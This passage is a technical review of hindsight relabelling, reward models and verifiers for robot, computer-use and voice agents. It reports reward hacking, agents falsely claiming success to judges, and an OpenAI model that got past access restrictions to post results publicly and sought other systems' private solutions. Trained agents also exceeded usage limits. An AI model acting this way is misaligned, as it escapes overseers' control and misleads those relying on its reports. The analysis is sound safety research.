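Occasional mistakes in judging runs matter more if the policy learns to cause them. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's verdicts as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

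This happened because Robometer gave most failures low scores but scored runs that opened the wrong drawer almost as highly as successes. Training makes a result more common if it scores above the results it replaces, so successes and wrong-drawer runs both increased. Two common checks did not reveal the problem, because the reward model could distinguish successes from failures overall and the policy's success rate rose during training.

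The problem also appeared on a real arm. Before this training, the arm failed by opening the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. The rate rose to 24.2% with policies trained on Robometer's scores and to 10.0% with policies trained on the simulator's record.

Luo and colleagues also measured the share of all simulated runs in which the arm opened the upper drawer further, including runs that opened the middle drawer as requested. This share rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with the simulator's record. This is one of the few direct measurements of an unrequested side effect becoming more common during training.

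LfH has some protection against this. It keeps an independent reward for the original task, while *CriticHack* replaced that reward with the model's verdict. Its new instruction also names the object the robot acted on by mistake, so opening the upper drawer becomes a success at "open the upper drawer". The risk is greater for the hindsight instructions, where success depends only on the vision-language model's verdict. A policy could improve at the original task while learning behaviour that the model wrongly marks as success on the hindsight instructions.

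Training can fail completely without an independent reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on an assembly task using only a vision-language model's verdicts. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

*CriticHack* includes a fix for the drawer problem. Before scoring a run, the researchers re-render its frames with every object the instruction doesn't mention returned to its starting position. Opening the wrong drawer then earns nothing, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. But the edit would also hide damage to those objects. If the arm knocked over a glass, the edited frames would show it still standing, so the judge couldn't penalise the fall.

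### Damage that the question leaves out

LfH's judge model compares the first and last frames of a run and checks each requirement in the instruction. It is also prompted to list every object that moved, but its verdict depends only on whether the robot completed the instruction. If the arm puts the tape in the bowl and knocks a glass off the table on the way, the judge may record that the glass moved and still answer "yes".

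This gap would be easy to narrow. LfH could also ask the model whether anything outside the instruction moved, fell, spilled or broke, and refuse to relabel the run if the answer was "yes" or "unsure". The model would still make mistakes, and it would need frames from the whole run. Chen warns that a judge that sees only a few frames can miss a brief contact or spill, and that a low error rate doesn't make it a safety monitor.

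Asking a better question about a video can't reveal damage that the camera didn't record. A gripper may crack the underside of a bowl, strip the thread of a screw or overload its own motor without any visible sign. Wear is even harder to catch, because a thousand acceptable runs can wear out a drawer slide even if each one does too little damage to detect.

*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains why video is a poor record of force. A camera shows how things move, and an observer has to infer the forces from that. If an arm presses twice as hard on a rigid table, the table looks the same. People with numbed fingertips have similar difficulty, even when they can see their hands. They can still pick up some objects, but they squeeze too hard and drop others.

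The LfH experiments measured task success but didn't report force or damage, so it is unknown whether relabelling makes an arm rougher. It plausibly could, because a gentle pull and a violent one get the same reward under a hindsight instruction such as "pull the microwave door open". This fault isn't unique to relabelling, since the original instruction usually doesn't mention force either, but LfH applies the same check to many more runs and tasks.

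### Adding touch and force

Other sensors can provide some of the missing evidence, though more data doesn't always help. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) studied simulated runs that a robot had wrongly recorded as successes. Joint speeds revealed 97% of the false successes in a task that required passing a cube from one arm to the other, but only 65% in a peg-insertion task, where a camera revealed 94%. Adding force data made no measurable difference. The simulator had no sensor noise, and Bedi warns that the differences in joint speed were too small for a real robot to measure.

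Touch has been more useful for training on real robots. *TaRL* (2026) learns a reward from recordings of how a soft fingertip sensor deforms during successful demonstrations. With this reward, a real arm's success rate at picking up a cube rose from 37% to 97%. Touch and vision were informative at different stages of a task, and combining them worked best. However, each new task needs its own tactile demonstrations and reward model, so the method suits a fixed task better than the unpredictable instructions that hindsight relabelling produces.

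*Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) may offer a way round this. It uses one verifier for images and another for touch, which compares sensor readings with a written description of the contact, such as "grasp lightly". In principle, a relabeller could add such a description to a hindsight instruction and check it against the readings. The method was designed to choose between predicted actions as the robot works, so somebody would have to test whether it can judge completed runs.

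Those rewards mainly help a robot complete its task, but *OmniTacTune* (2026) also uses touch to protect the equipment. If the fingertip sensor deforms beyond a set limit, the robot gets a large negative reward and the system resets it. This penalty doesn't depend on the instruction, so it suits relabelling. In the example with the tape, suppose one of the two successful runs pressed too hard and got −1 instead of 1. Its score would fall from 1.60 to −2.02, so training would discourage it even though it completed the hindsight instruction.

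As with the coding agents, the penalty has no effect if every run in the group gets it, so it would be safer to leave such a group out of the relabelled data. A single force limit is too crude for many tasks, since a force that is right for a stiff drawer could crush an egg. A fingertip sensor also can't detect a collision at the elbow.

Developers can start by recording force. *Tactile Modality Fusion for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the average maximum force alongside the success rate, so readers can see when a policy succeeds more often but also pushes harder. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) uses vacuum pressure to judge whether a suction gripper has a secure hold. Four of the sources in *FailBench* include force or sound recordings, but the benchmark doesn't use them. None of these projects relabels failed runs. A direct test would be to train two copies of a policy with LfH, one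 with a force limit on the relabelled runs and one without, and compare how hard each presses on tasks that don't mention force.

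## Computer screens and sound: checking what a text log does not record

A computer-use agent operates programs by clicking and typing, and it works from screenshots, which leave out most of what the computer stores. Suppose a user asks an agent to set the display language to Canadian French. The agent opens the wrong settings page, switches off automatic backups there, then finds the language page and picks ordinary French. The run fails, so a relabeller changes the instruction to "set the display language to French". The final screenshot supports the new instruction because it shows French menus, but it doesn't show that automatic backups are now off.

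A text log may not reveal this, because many of these agents record a click only as a pair of screen coordinates. A verifier can look in three other places:

- The final screen shows menus in French, but not the backup page.
- The sequence of screens may show the backup switch moving, if a screenshot caught it and the verifier notices.
- The stored settings show that backups are off, provided that the verifier checks them.

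*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates the same kinds of evidence. The screen shows the text of a note, but only the stored file shows whether the agent saved it. The paper also treats the agent's report that it has finished as a claim to check.

Screenshots sometimes contain no useful evidence. In one run from *CUARewardBench* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team, the agent had to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes, and no screenshot showed the file size. *OpenComputer* (2026) notes that a spreadsheet can look right while one hidden formula is wrong. State checks also miss some failures that appear only on the screen, so *StatePortal* (2026), a method for testing software, requires a state check to pass and also checks the screen.

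### How often judges accept failed runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 web runs from four language-model agents. Experts reviewed each run's screenshots, actions and written reasoning and decided whether it had succeeded. The researchers then tested 12 language-model judges against the experts' decisions. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted as successes had failed.

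*CUARewardBench* did the same for 272 runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in a virtual machine. Its annotators also counted a run as a failure if it left unintended changes that someone would have to fix. The table includes recall, the share of true successes that a judge accepts.

| Judge | Runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best language-model judge, Lù and colleagues | Web | 69.8% | 83.1% |
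| The web benchmarks' own rules | Web | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Best single judge, *CUARewardBench* | Desktop | 82.9% | 77.0% |
| Judge that reads the screens once, Sun and colleagues | Desktop | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| *VeriCUA*, which also queries the system | Desktop | 80.3% | 71.3% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because precision depends on how many runs actually succeeded. The 2025 figures also come from models that are now old.

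Many of the mistakes come from believing the agent. In one of the web runs, a user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, the agent claimed to have applied a search filter and the judge repeated the claim. *CUARewardBench* examined 53 mistakes by its best judge and attributed 19 to faulty reasoning and 16 to misread screenshots. One of the misread screenshots showed a line of text that the agent had crossed out except for the last few characters.

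A judge can also miss evidence in the middle of a long run. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites, and WebJudge, a judge that picks out important intermediate screenshots. In *WebRetriever* (2026), WebJudge agreed with people on 81% to 89% of runs, depending on the agent and the model behind the judge. *StructAgent* (2026) used a similar judge, which agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 runs. It wrongly accepted 7 runs and wrongly rejected 14.

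High agreement can hide many false acceptances when most runs fail. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, therefore measured false acceptances and false rejections separately, on 140 runs labelled by their own annotators and 106 labelled by outside annotators. WebJudge accepted 22% of the failed runs in the first set and 40% in the second. Replacing its model with the newer GPT-5.2 cut those rates to 7% and 26%, but WebJudge then rejected 57% and 29% of the successful runs.

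Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, turns the task into a checklist and selects the most relevant screenshots for each item. On two test sets, it wrongly accepted 1% and 8% of failures and wrongly rejected 32% and 31% of successes. The 8% is probably the better guide to new runs, because the developers had refined the verifier on the set where it wrongly accepted 1%.

Human labels can also be wrong. After the outside annotators read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have been correcting oversights or deferring to the verifier. Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 runs that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successes, and judged 8 of them failures.

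Judges did much worse at noticing side effects like the disabled backups. Lù and colleagues asked a judge built on GPT-4o mini, a small model, whether each agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended effects. When the judge read a text description of the final page, it found 71% of the runs with such actions, but only 7% of the runs it flagged actually had them. Those percentages would fit a judge that found 51 of 72 such runs in a test set of 1,106. In that case, about 6.5% of all runs had such actions, so flagging runs at random would have been almost as precise. When the judge saw the final screenshot instead, it found only 32% of these runs.

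### Why a false acceptance costs more than a false rejection

Wrongly accepting a relabelled run is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the agent trains on a mistake and nobody knows which example to remove. A developer who loses a training example to a wrong rejection can collect another.

Suppose the best web judge in the table, a language model, accepts 1,000 relabelled runs. At 69.8% precision, 698 of those labels are right and 302 are wrong. Its recall implies that it also rejects about 142 good runs. The benchmarks' own rules, applied to the same runs, would accept about 470 good runs and 91 bad ones, and reject about 370 good ones. If the developer collected about 49% more runs to make up the difference, the rules would accept about 700 good runs and 135 bad ones, fewer than half the judge's 302 errors.

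Ding's condition for training on imperfect labels gives the same ranking. At 69.8% precision, training helps only if a wrong label does less than 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At 83.8%, the limit is 5.2 times. The harm from a label that teaches an agent to switch off backups could easily exceed either limit.

These precision figures come from judging runs against their original instructions. For hindsight instructions, precision would also depend on how often the relabeller writes one that fits the run. If WebJudge made errors at the rates measured on the 140 runs, and half of the new instructions fit, about 75% of the accepted labels would be correct. If only one in five fit, the figure would fall to 43%.

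The preference for strict judges is weaker when accepted and rejected runs both train the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that, in methods like GRPO, verifier errors scale the training signal by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of failures that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ is the share of successes that it rejects. A judge that accepts 5% of failures and rejects 35% of successes has *J* = 0.6, and so does a judge with those two rates swapped. But if half the runs are true successes, 93% of the runs that the strict judge accepts are correct, compared with 73% for the lenient one. The two judges would be equally useful for GRPO and very different for supervised fine-tuning on accepted runs.

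That formula uses one error rate for all failures, but in the robot-drawer experiment the judge favoured one kind of failure. People using GRPO therefore still need to find out which failures a judge accepts.

### Running the new task again

A developer can test a new instruction by giving it to the agent and seeing what happens, instead of asking a judge whether it fits an old run. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to build a collection of written advice that the agent consults during later tasks. Like ECHO, BREW leaves the model's weights unchanged.

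On OSWorld, BREW started with 20 training tasks and relabelled about ten failed runs:

1. A language model summarises the failed run, including the agent's main decisions and the point where it went wrong.
2. The model writes a new task that fits what the agent did.
3. The agent attempts the new task from the beginning.
4. A grader marks the second attempt as a pass or a fail.
5. Another model call draws lessons from that attempt and adds them to the advice.

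Kirtania and colleagues report that about half of the failures became successes, and that the share of runs that passed rose from half to about two thirds. These figures aren't quite consistent. If half of the failures became successes and the new attempts replaced the old ones, 75% of the runs would pass. If BREW kept the old failures and added all the new attempts, as its pseudocode indicates, the share would still be 50%.

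Relabelling improved the results. With one pair of models, the agent completed 61.7% of 349 OSWorld test tasks, compared with 56.8% for BREW without relabelling and 53.3% without any advice. Relabelling therefore added about 17 completed tasks, or about 9 with a newer model in the pair. It also raised scores on a customer-service benchmark and a spreadsheet benchmark, by 3.4 and 1.7 points. It helped with all three of BREW's methods of searching for good advice, although two of them have identical OSWorld scores in every comparison, which is either a coincidence or a reporting error. Building the advice with relabelling required about 40% more model calls.

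Running the task again can also expose lucky successes, but the test can cause damage. In the lock example, forcing works 30% of the time, so an agent that re-ran the 30 lucky runs and forced the lock each time would jam about 21 doors. BREW would record those attempts as failures to open the door.

The method is therefore best suited to tasks that can safely be repeated. OSWorld can restore its virtual machine between attempts, but re-running "order the cheapest copper wire" on a real shop's website places another order. A separate paper, also called *VeriCUA* (2026), has a similar requirement because its verifier repeats the agent's recorded run before each check.

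Even a successful re-run doesn't prove that the original run satisfied the new instruction, since the agent may have taken a different route. The re-run also tests only what the grader checks. If the agent set the language to French but switched off the backups in both runs, a grader that checked only the language would pass both. OSWorld's scripts check the outcomes of its own tasks, so each new task needs a new check, preferably one that includes the settings the agent should leave alone.

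### What a transcript loses

Sound creates the same problem for a voice agent whose runs a developer stores as text. A transcript can contain every word correctly and still leave out whether the agent met its instruction. These are constructed examples:

| Constraint | Transcript | What the recording reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message quietly because a child is asleep | The correct message | The agent read it at full volume |
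| Let the caller finish speaking | Two complete sentences, one after the other | The agent talked over the caller |
| Apologise sincerely | "I'm so sorry about that" | The agent sounded sarcastic |
| Accept payment instructions only from the account holder | "Yes, send it" | Somebody else gave the approval |

A relabeller that reads only the transcript could describe these runs as "read the message", "answer the caller", "apologise" and "send the payment when the user approves". Omitting the tone of an apology may be harmless, but the payment rule protects somebody, and the transfer may be irreversible.

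AgentHER, LfH and BREW relabel from text, screenshots or video, not sound, so the danger with sound is inferred from how relabelling works. The most relevant measurements come from research on models that judge recorded speech.

In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025), people and models rated the style of role-played dialogues on a five-point scale. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.253. Two audio models each had an average correlation with people of just over 0.30, so they agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. But a correlation of 0.30 means one set of scores accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other, which is too little to support a confident label for a single run.

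*SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) reports much higher figures. On a sample of 416 pairs of responses, the correlation between rankings based on the judge's verdicts and rankings based on people's verdicts was 0.90 for Chinese and 1.00 for English. But a judge can get many individual pairs wrong and still produce the right ranking if its mistakes average out. Relabelling requires the right verdict on each run, so even a perfect ranking doesn't show that the judge's labels would be reliable.

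A model given the recording may still ignore how the speaker sounds. In preliminary tests for *ParaS2S* (2025), audio models tended to guess vocal traits from the words. Such a model might report a sincere tone for "I'm so sorry" however the speaker said it. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) also questions whether a model with access to sound can reason reliably about tone and style.

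*ParaS2S* deals with this in stages. Specialised models extract the words and the vocal traits separately, and a language model then judges the written results. The training data for these specialised models includes identical words in different styles, so the words alone don't determine the answer. Developers could test a relabeller similarly, by giving it the same sentence in a sincere and a sarcastic voice, or from the account holder and a stranger. If its verdict never changed, it would have no basis for checking the constraint. Passing the test for tone wouldn't show that it could identify speakers or detect interruptions.

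### Checks that reduce false acceptances

The most direct way to detect the disabled backups is the before-and-after comparison suggested for coding agents. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone, stores its full state as structured data and reports any change outside the task's expected outcome as an unexpected side effect. It can also undo a simulated transfer or deletion after each run.

A relabeller could accidentally defeat this check by basing the list of permitted changes on the run itself. The list might then include "backups off", and the comparison would find nothing wrong. The list should therefore come from the original instruction.

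State checks need to look in the right place. Sun and colleagues tested programs that a language model had written to check tasks in scientific software. Only 50.9% of the runs they accepted had succeeded, partly because the programs looked for results in the wrong locations. *VeriCUA* inspects the application before it writes a check, and 77.4% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. On simulated Android phones, adding state checks to screen checks let it decide more cases but didn't change its rate of false acceptances. These results treat the benchmarks' own checks as correct, so accepting a run with a side effect that the benchmark ignored wouldn't count as a mistake.

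Verifiers should also avoid causing new damage. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) lets the verifier interact with the live system when screenshots aren't enough, and those interactions could change a setting. *VeriCUA* limits its verifier to a fixed list of read-only commands and checks whether the stored data it consults is the same before and after verification.

Records of web traffic can show actions that are hard to see on a page. The judge in *WebRetriever* reads the requests that a page sends, for example to check that a search filter took effect. It agreed with people on about 97% of runs. The WebJudge versions it was compared with used a different language model, so the request data may not explain all of its improvement over them.

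Giving a judge more evidence to read at once doesn't always help. When Lù and colleagues gave the GPT-4o mini judge both a screenshot and a text description of the page, its precision was 62.1%, compared with 64.5% with the screenshot alone. The Universal Verifier's method of matching screenshots to particular requirements seems more promising. The verifier also searches the run separately for unrequested actions, such as buying a warranty along with a product, because a checklist written from the task can't cover every possible harm.

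*Fara-1.5* (2026) applies a stricter rule when filtering training runs for computer-use agents. It rejects any run that passes a "critical point", a step where the agent should have consulted the user, without prior approval. A relabelling pipeline could apply this rule before it writes a new instruction, so that a run that ordered copper wire without approval wouldn't be relabelled as a success at the task "order the copper wire".

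Requiring two judges to agree also removes mistakes, especially if they come from different model families. AgentHER likewise uses two models, though one writes the instruction that the other checks. The counts below follow from the percentages in *CUARewardBench*, which had 139 successful runs and 133 failed ones:

| Who must accept the run | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
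| One model | 107 | 22 | 82.9% |
| The same model, run twice | 91 | 17 | 84.3% |
| Models from two families | 82 | 9 | 90.1% |

Requiring two judgments from the same model to agree removed 5 bad runs but also 16 good ones. Requiring agreement between judges from two model families removed 13 bad runs and 25 good ones. But agreement can't help when every judge lacks the same evidence. Two judges shown only the final French menus will both miss the disabled backups.

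A judge can also abstain. *CUARewardBench* tested a combination that gave a verdict only if three judgements, from two models and two prompts, agreed. It reached a verdict on only about 65% of runs, but 89.8% of the runs it accepted had succeeded and 93.3% of those it rejected had failed. *VeriCUA* abstained on 18% to 30% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and was right on 89% to 95% of the rest.

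In supervised training on accepted runs, abstaining has the same effect as rejecting, because the run stays out of the data either way. The difference matters when the model is trained on rejected runs as failures. LfH gives an unclear run half a reward and keeps it in the group, whereas a pipeline that abstained could leave it out. *CUARewardBench* didn't test its combination in training, and its developers warn that the filter might discard some of the most useful runs. The discarded runs could include careful ones if unusual precautions make a run harder to judge.

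## Long tasks that succeed in part

The longer an agent works on a task, the more likely a single run is to contain both valuable work and lasting damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a run. An internal model, trained to work alone for long periods, attempted the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update.

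OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules, got past the restrictions on outside access and posted its result publicly.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, so the post could not be undone. Six successive world records cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The disclosure may have done little harm here, but the same behaviour with a customer's data could be serious.

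After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low-severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI doesn't give detection rates or say that it relabelled these runs.

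A developer could train on a run like this by giving it a single reward, scoring it by the share of requirements it met, relabelling the useful part, or crediting each step separately.

### Meeting nine requirements out of ten

Suppose a research task has ten requirements. Nine concern the work, such as repeating each test and recording the settings, and the tenth forbids publishing anything. In a group of eight runs, one meets the first nine requirements and then publishes its results. The other seven publish nothing, but each meets only six of the ten requirements, counting the ban. The table shows each run's reward and its GRPO score, which is positive if training makes the run more likely.

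| Reward | Publishing run: reward | Publishing run: score | Each other run: reward | Each other run: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the run meets everything, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of requirements met | 0.9 | +2.65 | 0.6 | −0.38 |
| Share met, with a veto for publishing | 0 | −2.65 | 0.6 | +0.38 |

The all-or-nothing reward provides no training signal. The average makes the publishing run the best example in the group, the same flaw the share-of-constraints reward had with text instructions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the general problem. When a reward averages over a checklist, a response can miss a critical item and make up the lost reward by satisfying easier ones.

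Giving the ban more weight helps only if the weight is large enough. If the ban has weight *w* and the other requirements have weight 1, the publishing run scores 9/(9 + *w*) and each of the others scores (5 + *w*)/(9 + *w*). So *w* must be above 4 to rank the publishing run below the others in this group, and above 9 to rank it below a run that obeyed the ban but met no other requirement. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, uses a weighted average with larger weights for high-impact behaviour, so its protection depends on choosing those weights well.

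A veto avoids this trade-off. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward *r* by the verdict on each hard constraint:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \times \prod_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the response obeyed constraint *k* and 0 if it broke it. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for banking agents, also gives a score of zero if a run fails any mandatory requirement. The rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is looser. It sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so a response can partly meet one and keep its reward. That may be sensible for a criterion about quality. For a ban on publishing, it would let a run through if the judge decided that the agent had "partly" obeyed.

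A veto also discards information, because a run that publishes after excellent work gets the same zero as one that publishes after doing nothing. An agent that does nothing at all scores higher than either, because it gets 0.1 for obeying the ban.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that requirements can also depend on one another, which a simple checklist does not capture. Suppose one of the nine requirements was to have another researcher confirm the result, and the agent met it only because an outsider read the public post. A simple average would give the agent extra credit for this, even though it resulted from breaking the ban.

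### Relabelling only the useful part

The developer could instead keep the research and label it "find a better learning-rate schedule". As with the PocketOS deletion, the cut would have to come before the agent started looking for a way around the restrictions. In OpenAI's example, that search took about an hour. Even a well-placed cut leaves problems that get worse with length. These problems follow from how segments work, but the experiments described below didn't test relabelled segments.

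Harm may appear only after a segment ends. Suppose an agent is asked to reduce storage costs and shortens how long a company keeps its backups. Costs fall within an hour, so the relabeller ends the segment there and marks it as a success. Thirty hours later, somebody needs a backup that no longer exists. A relabeller should therefore read the whole run before approving any part of it, though some harm will appear only after the run ends.

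A segment may also start from a state that the agent reached by doing damage. In another of OpenAI's incidents, the model found that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to obtain them. If an agent obtained such solutions and used them to write a correct answer, a segment containing only the writing would look harmless, although the agent could not have written that answer without the breach. Rewarding that segment could also make the agent more likely to repeat the breach if the training method learns values, as Hindsight Experience Replay does, because the value of a state affects the value of the actions that lead to it.

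The rules may change during a long task. In an example from *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), a user withdraws permission to use an outside service and later restores it for public data only. The instruction for a segment that starts after this exchange would need to state the current rule. Otherwise, a run that sent private data to the service would look acceptable.

The final state can be misleading too. In one of Shen's environments, an agent can publish a product with an out-of-date test report and then renew the report. At the end, the product is published and the report is current, but the agent published without valid evidence. Shen therefore checks the full history for violations. A relabeller needs the same history, even if training will use only a small part of it.

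Long segments also cause technical trouble, because they compound the importance ratios that made exact corrections impractical for robot arms.

### Hindsight credit assignment

If some steps in a run were useful and others harmful, it makes sense to credit them separately. Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares how likely an action was before and after the outcome is known. For an action *a* in state *s*, the ratio is

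$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{outcome} \mid s)}$$

Here π is the agent's policy, and *h* is the probability that the agent took this action, given how the run ended. The two fractions are equal by Bayes' rule.

In the lock example, suppose the agent forces half the locks and fetches the key for the rest. Forcing works 30% of the time and the key always works, so 65% of the doors open. Given that a door opened, the ratio is 0.3/0.65 ≈ 0.46 for forcing and 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54 for fetching the key. The exact ratio reduces the credit for forcing a lock that happened to open, whereas relabelling each run by its own outcome counts that run as a full success.

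*h* is hard to estimate for language-model agents because there are so many possible actions. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then gives to each action it took. The method, HCAPO, multiplies the run's final reward by the estimated ratio, standardises the result, and adds it to the run's GRPO score. The extra pass takes only about 8.3% of training time because the model doesn't generate any new text.

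HCAPO divides each action's hindsight score by the average hindsight score in the run, whereas the exact ratio divides it by the action's original probability. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out in *RELACE* that an action can score highly in hindsight because it was already the obvious choice. If an action had a probability of 0.9 both before and after the outcome was known, the exact ratio would be 1, but HCAPO could still give it extra credit. RELACE therefore scores every action with and without the outcome, then compares the weighted rewards of actions that different runs took in the same state.

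Other methods credit steps without this ratio. GiGPO (2025) compares the rewards that followed different actions in the same state, and GraphGPO (2026) measures progress along the shortest path found in a group of runs. The table gives a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rates in ALFWorld (the simulated household) and WebShop (the simulated shop).

| Method | Source of the figures | ALFWorld | WebShop |
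|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, with one score for the whole run | Tan and colleagues | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | Tan and colleagues | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| HCAPO | Tan and colleagues | 87.0% | 68.5% |
| GiGPO | Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 90.9% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO | Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 92.7% | 78.7% |
| RELACE | Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 96.4% | 79.4% |

Step-level credit clearly helps. With a seven-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of tasks in ALFWorld and 73.8% in WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. The ranking of the step-level methods is much less certain. The two papers took their GiGPO results from different earlier work, and those results differ by about 4 percentage points in ALFWorld and 9 in WebShop. HCAPO narrowly beats GiGPO on one set of results and loses to it on the other.

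*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the ratio for actions that always have the same result. The ratio becomes the probability of success from the state after the action, divided by the probability of success from the state before it. GraphHCA estimates these probabilities by combining a group of runs into a map of states, with a discount for longer routes. In ALFWorld, its success rate was up to 24.6 points higher than GRPO's and up to 4.7 points higher than that of the best competing step-level method.

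In an environment with random results, the shortcut would bring back some of the bias towards luck. An attempt to force the door that happened to work would get a credit of 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54, the same as fetching the key. Attempts that caused a jam would get very low credit, but this would offset the bias only if the group contained enough of them.

### Useful actions can still be forbidden

Hindsight credit measures how much an action helped, so it can favour a forbidden action that helps a lot. Suppose an agent solves a problem 10% of the time by itself and 90% of the time if it first copies somebody's private solution. If it copies in 20% of runs, its overall success rate is 26%. Dividing each action's success rate by the overall rate gives 0.9/0.26 ≈ 3.5 for copying and 0.1/0.26 ≈ 0.4 for working independently. Training would therefore give copying about nine times as much credit as working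 independently.

The GitHub post was different because the agent had already made its discovery and didn't need to publish it, so the post should get little credit for the discovery. But HCAPO and RELACE both remove negative step-level corrections from successful runs, to avoid punishing good actions because of noise. A verifier that checked only the research would count this run as a success. If the run scored 1.2 and the correction for the post was −0.8, the post would normally get 0.4. With the negative correction removed, it would get the full 1.2.

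A developer could count a run as successful only if it broke no prohibition. The ratio for copying would then be zero. However, any run that broke a prohibition would also get a final reward of zero, and, as Chakrabarti and Indurthi note, multiplying a hindsight weight by zero gives zero for every step. The weights would no longer separate the good research from the forbidden post.

GraphHCA might do better here, because it also uses other runs that passed through the same states. Suppose 60% of runs that reach a certain point go on to succeed without publishing anything. Publishing would reduce the chance of an acceptable result to zero, so GraphHCA would assign the blame to the post and could still credit the earlier research. This follows from the formula, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test it. Each state's record would also have to include whether the agent had already published something.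 Long research runs may seldom pass through identical states, whereas runs in a small simulated house often do.

Like the relevance labels for web agents, step-level credit may discourage precautions. In WebShop, runs averaged about 7.8 steps with GRPO and 5.8 with HCAPO. The shorter runs are an improvement if the missing steps were aimless clicks, but on a live system one of those steps might have been a check for a backup.

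### How checking errors accumulate

Relabelling segments and crediting steps both depend on finding the harmful actions. If a verifier catches each irreversible action with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it catches all *n* of them with probability $p^n$. With *p* = 0.95, this falls quickly:

| Irreversible actions in the run | Chance of catching all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
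| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |

To catch all 20 actions in 95% of runs, the verifier would have to catch each one with a probability of about 99.7%.

These figures matter most when a developer wants to keep parts of the run, because one missed action could end up in a segment labelled as a success. A developer who discards the whole run if it contains a forbidden action needs to catch only one, so this veto is quite robust when there are several. It misses a lone forbidden action, like the GitHub post, 5% of the time.

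Length causes a different problem for vetoes, because each extra step gives the verifier another chance to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps, the veto will discard about 98% of harmless 200-step runs. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will discard about 18%.

In practice, a verifier's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it doesn't recognise one kind of deletion, it will probably miss it every time. This makes the chance of catching everything in an average run higher than the table suggests, but it concentrates the errors in one kind of action, which training could make more common. OpenAI also found that each step in a series can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result. A verifier that judges each step separately could miss the problem even if it judged every step correctly.

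### What it costs to penalise violations separately

Developers worry that a strict penalty will make an agent give up too easily. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model went beyond what it was asked to do. According to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult.

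Shen measured this trade-off with a four-billion-parameter model. In one set of tasks, the agent completed jobs using its own computing capacity and an outside service. The instructions limited its use of the service, but the software let it exceed the limit and produce more useful work that way. One version of the model was rewarded only for the amount of work it completed. Another received the same reward, minus 1 if it broke a rule at any point. Such a penalty must be larger than the extra reward available from breaking the rule.

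| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Runs that completed the task safely | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
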